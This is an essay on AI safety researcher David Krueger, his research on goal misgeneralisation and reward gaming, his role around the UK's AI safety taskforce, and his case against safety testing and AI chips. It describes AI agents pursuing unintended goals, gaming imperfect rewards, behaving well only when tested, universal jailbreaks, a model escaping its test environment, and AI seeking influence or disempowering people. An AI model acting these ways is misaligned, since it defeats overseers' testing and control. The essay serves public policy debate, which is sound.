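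## What did Krueger contribute, and why does he now reject the approach?

David Krueger had been worried about AI for more than a decade when the UK government hired him. In 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning and concluded that the method might produce superintelligent AI, systems much smarter than people in every area, within a few decades. He went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping the experts would have good reasons not to worry. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he found "nobody was really thinking about it".

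Krueger trained at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, until 2021. In 2018 he interned at DeepMind, where he studied the incentives that training gives AI systems. A news recommender, for example, can make its predictions more accurate by learning what its readers like, but also by making their tastes more predictable. In 2021 he became an assistant professor at Cambridge.

### Goal misgeneralisation

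One of the best-known results from his Cambridge years is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues, with Krueger as last author. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right end of the level. Once the agent could play well, the researchers moved the coin, and the agent often ignored it and ran to the end.

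The agent could still jump gaps and avoid monsters, but it used these skills for the wrong purpose, which the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct, but on every training level "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward, so training didn't favour the first over the second. The agent may not have had a goal in any rich sense, and may simply have learned to keep moving right.

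A tester who used only levels like the training ones would have seen the agent get the coin nearly every time, and more of the same tests would not have helped. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations drawn from the same source as the tests. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the error much rarer. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which feature to vary, and nobody has a full list of such features for a general-purpose model.

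Later work found the same pattern in language models. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed a model some worked arithmetic problems that required asking the user for two missing numbers. Given a problem with nothing missing, it still generated a pointless question before answering.

Krueger also studied a different failure, in which the reward itself is wrong. CIFAR, the Canadian research institute that funds his chair, lists a 2022 paper on "reward gaming" among his main publications in its profile *David Krueger*. In that paper, Joar Skalse, Krueger and two colleagues asked when a designer can safely train a system on an imperfect measure of what they want. They called a measure safe if raising the score could never make the true outcome worse. They proved that if a system can choose among all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of them, essentially no imperfect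 measure is safe, except trivial ones such as giving everything the same score. The theorem doesn't establish how bad the outcome will be, and a measure can fail the test while working well in practice.

### From the extinction statement to the discussion paper

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, more than 100 professors of AI, and Krueger. He has said several times, including in his testimony in Canada, that he initiated the statement.

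Krueger told Henri Mattila in two interviews in 2026 that he had hoped governments would react more strongly than they did. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that this hope was the background to Krueger's decision to work for the British government.

Krueger says in his CV that he helped organise the Bletchley summit and co-authored *Frontier AI*, the discussion paper that the government published for it in October 2023. *Frontier AI* names eight expert reviewers, including Bengio, but no authors. His CV is therefore the only source for his authorship, though it is not unusual for a civil service paper to have no named authors.

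The paper describes two ways in which people might lose control of AI. In one, they hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or risky. In the other, AI systems actively seek influence. That would require a system with both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious user or from a goal that the developers never intended. The government cited the CoinRun study as one of several laboratory examples of such unintended goals.

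The government saw only early signs of the relevant abilities in the models of 2023, such as keeping up a lie in a simple game. No system could yet survive and copy itself on the internet without help. The paper reports that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility, and calls catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It recommends further research and states that it does not represent government policy.

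The same month, Krueger signed a much stronger document as a Cambridge academic. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. It also said governments must be ready to license the most capable future systems and to pause their development if worrying abilities appeared. A government paper has to reflect more views than one researcher's, so the difference between the two papers doesn't show that Krueger changed his mind.

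### His title and dates

The records disagree about what Krueger was called and how long he stayed:

| Source | Title | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Taskforce, September 2023 | None | The weeks before the summit |
| Computer Weekly and BusinessCloud, September 2023 | "Consultative role" | Not given |
| Hogarth, February 2024 | None | Six months |
| Krueger's CV | Research Director | September to December 2023 |
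| CIFAR | Research Director | Not given |
| Mattila, 2026 | None | Six months, ending in early 2024 |

The dates are the smaller problem. Hogarth's report of 5 February came five months after the announcement of 7 September. Hogarth may have rounded up, or Krueger may have started in August, when the Taskforce was already recruiting. The CV may leave out an informal period at either end.

Krueger's claim to have been a research director is plausible, but the government's published reports don't confirm it. In February 2024 Hogarth referred to Gal, Irving and Summerfield as "our three Research Directors" and to Krueger only as an assistant professor, but Krueger was leaving by then. Hogarth also used the title loosely, as in Chowdhury's case, so Krueger could have held it without an announcement. The CIFAR profile is weak evidence, because institutions usually base such profiles on what the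 person sends them.

### His reasons for leaving

Krueger told Mattila that he quit "pretty quickly", mainly for two reasons. He could not continue his public outreach while working for the government, and he thought the Institute's work, mostly technical research and safety testing, was not adequate to the risk. Hogarth reported that Krueger was returning to "academia and advocacy", which fits the first reason, but did not mention the second.

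People's accounts of why they left a job can change over two years, but there is some evidence from the time. On 9 December 2023, when he was still at the Institute according to his CV, Krueger gave a short talk to other safety researchers called *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023). He argued that safety is not purely a technical problem, and ended by saying that the world might have to forgo AI "to a significant extent for a long time".

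One of his arguments concerned what he called the ditch of danger. Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a strong incentive to deploy it. Krueger imagined a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. In a world of eight billion people, each deployment would cause an average of 8,000 deaths, yet the owner's chance of dying would be only one in a million. If enough owners accepted that risk, the chance of catastrophe would pass one half after about 700,000 independent deployments.

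His other main argument was about speed. An organisation that keeps people in charge may need weeks to discuss its results and decide what to do next, whereas an AI system might need milliseconds. Keeping people involved would therefore put an organisation at a severe disadvantage to competitors who removed them. Better testing would solve neither problem, which is probably why a testing institute did not satisfy him.

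### What he thinks is wrong with safety testing

Mattila writes in his introduction that Krueger has described many of the current methods as "silly" and "BS", but gives no source, date or context. Krueger does use "silly" in one of his essays, to describe how AI researchers once regarded talk of machines having goals. The two words are therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about the Institute.

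Krueger told Mattila that safety testing is immature and "provides false assurances". In Canada, he said that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger separates alignment from assurance, the problem of finding out whether alignment has succeeded. People often conflate the two, and he thinks assurance may be much harder. Developers shape a model's goals by trial and error rather than programming them, a process he compares to training a dog with treats. He argues that when a company calls its model aligned, it means only that the model seems aligned to its staff. A more capable model might also behave well because it has worked out that someone is testing it.

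The UK government had accepted much of this before Krueger left. In October 2023 it described safety testing as ad hoc and without established standards. It added that nobody could test every possible input, and that predicting a model's behaviour from the tested inputs was an open problem. The Institute also does not certify models as safe.

The dispute is therefore about what imperfect tests are good for. If they can reveal danger, they can be used to warn people, which is much of what the Taskforce wanted from them. Most of the results the Institute has published about safeguards are warnings, including the universal jailbreaks it found in every system it tested. The charge of false assurance fits better when a company or a minister treats a model as trustworthy just because somebody tested it. Krueger would also put the burden of proof on developers. After an OpenAI model escaped its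 test environment, Krueger wrote that OpenAI had to show with very high confidence that the model hadn't copied itself elsewhere, regardless of whether people thought such copying was unlikely.

### Losing influence gradually

Even perfect tests of individual models would miss the danger that Krueger and five co-authors described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to run them. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI does the work, that reason weakens, and so does people's power to object.

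Competition drives the process. Krueger told Mattila that a company whose managers make their own decisions would lose to one that leaves decisions to AI, and that shareholders might even sue a company for relying on human judgement. The people who handed the most decisions to AI would end up with the most money, but their AI would decide how to spend it. In the extreme case, successful companies could keep trading with one another after no people were left.

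The idea was not entirely new in 2025. The UK government listed nearly the same idea first among the ways of losing control in its discussion paper, and cited several earlier essays for it. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that Krueger wrote that passage.

Mattila objected that people are very good at resisting technology, even when it would benefit them, and that many poor and isolated countries keep their sovereignty despite being far behind. Krueger replied that those who refuse AI will become weak and easy to exploit, and that many governments are already puppets in practice. His reply explains why refusing AI would be harmful, but not why laws couldn't require human decisions in the places that matter most. To show that, he would also have to argue that any country with such laws would lose to countries without them. This is plausible for armies and some industries, but less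 obvious for courts or elections. The same claim also explains why he wants an international agreement.

### Evitable and the chips

Krueger moved to the University of Montreal in 2024 and founded Evitable, a nonprofit, in 2025. He is on leave from the university for 2026 to work on it. Evitable aims to inform and organise the public and to end the race to develop superintelligence. Krueger has written that he wants people in ten years to look back on the race much as they now look back on slavery.

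In *AI is not inevitable*, the essay that launched Evitable, Krueger proposed getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Building more powerful AI takes enormous computing power, and only a few companies can make the chips, so governments would have a small number of places to control. He compared this to limits on nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons have slowly spread despite those limits, but he thinks governments would find it easier to stop something that nobody has built yet.

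Krueger told Mattila that on the current path human extinction is "more likely than not", and that superhuman AI will probably arrive within four years. But the essay's argument requires only that the risk is large and that there is an alternative that isn't horrible. He admits he doesn't know whether his plan is the best one, but says he hasn't heard a better one. In Canada he acknowledged that there might be cheaper ways to do it.

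Critics will dispute that the alternative is "non-horrible". Mattila objects that enforcing such limits would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, that society would lose the gains in productivity, and that heavy regulation tends to favour firms with political connections. Krueger's comparison with nuclear weapons also overlooks the fact that businesses already use advanced chips for ordinary work, so a ban would impose economic costs at once to prevent a harm that many voters and experts still doubt. Those costs are justified if his estimate of the risk is even roughly right, but they may not be if the risk is much smaller, and governments can't work out from his appeal to uncertainty how much to give up.

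### The case for working inside government

Geoffrey Irving joined the Institute as Krueger was leaving and became its Chief Scientist. Unlike Krueger, he argued in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that technical work inside government does change policy. Earlier, in *Why I joined AISI*, he had given the need for coordination, which he called "important and under-resourced", as a reason for taking the job. Irving was judging work he had helped to lead, so his view needs the same caution as Krueger's account of why he left.

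The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a related case when it founded the Institute. It argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could test for some national security risks because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A campaign group can't do that work. An international limit on AI would also need inspectors able to assess what a system can do, so Krueger's plan would probably need people with the Institute's skills.

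Krueger and Irving seem closer on the technical problem than on what to do about it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* (March 2026), a summary of an interview with Irving, described the theory of machine learning as fragile and warned that current safety techniques might not be highly reliable. Irving's answer was to improve the techniques and keep governments informed.

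Krueger doubts that information is enough. In his December 2023 talk, he pointed out that scientists had agreed about climate change for roughly 40 years and the problem remained unsolved, while AI researchers had not yet reached agreement. Irving could fairly reply that governments without their own experts would do worse. But the Institute can't make a company share a model or stop it from releasing one, so its influence depends on whether ministers and companies choose to act on its findings.
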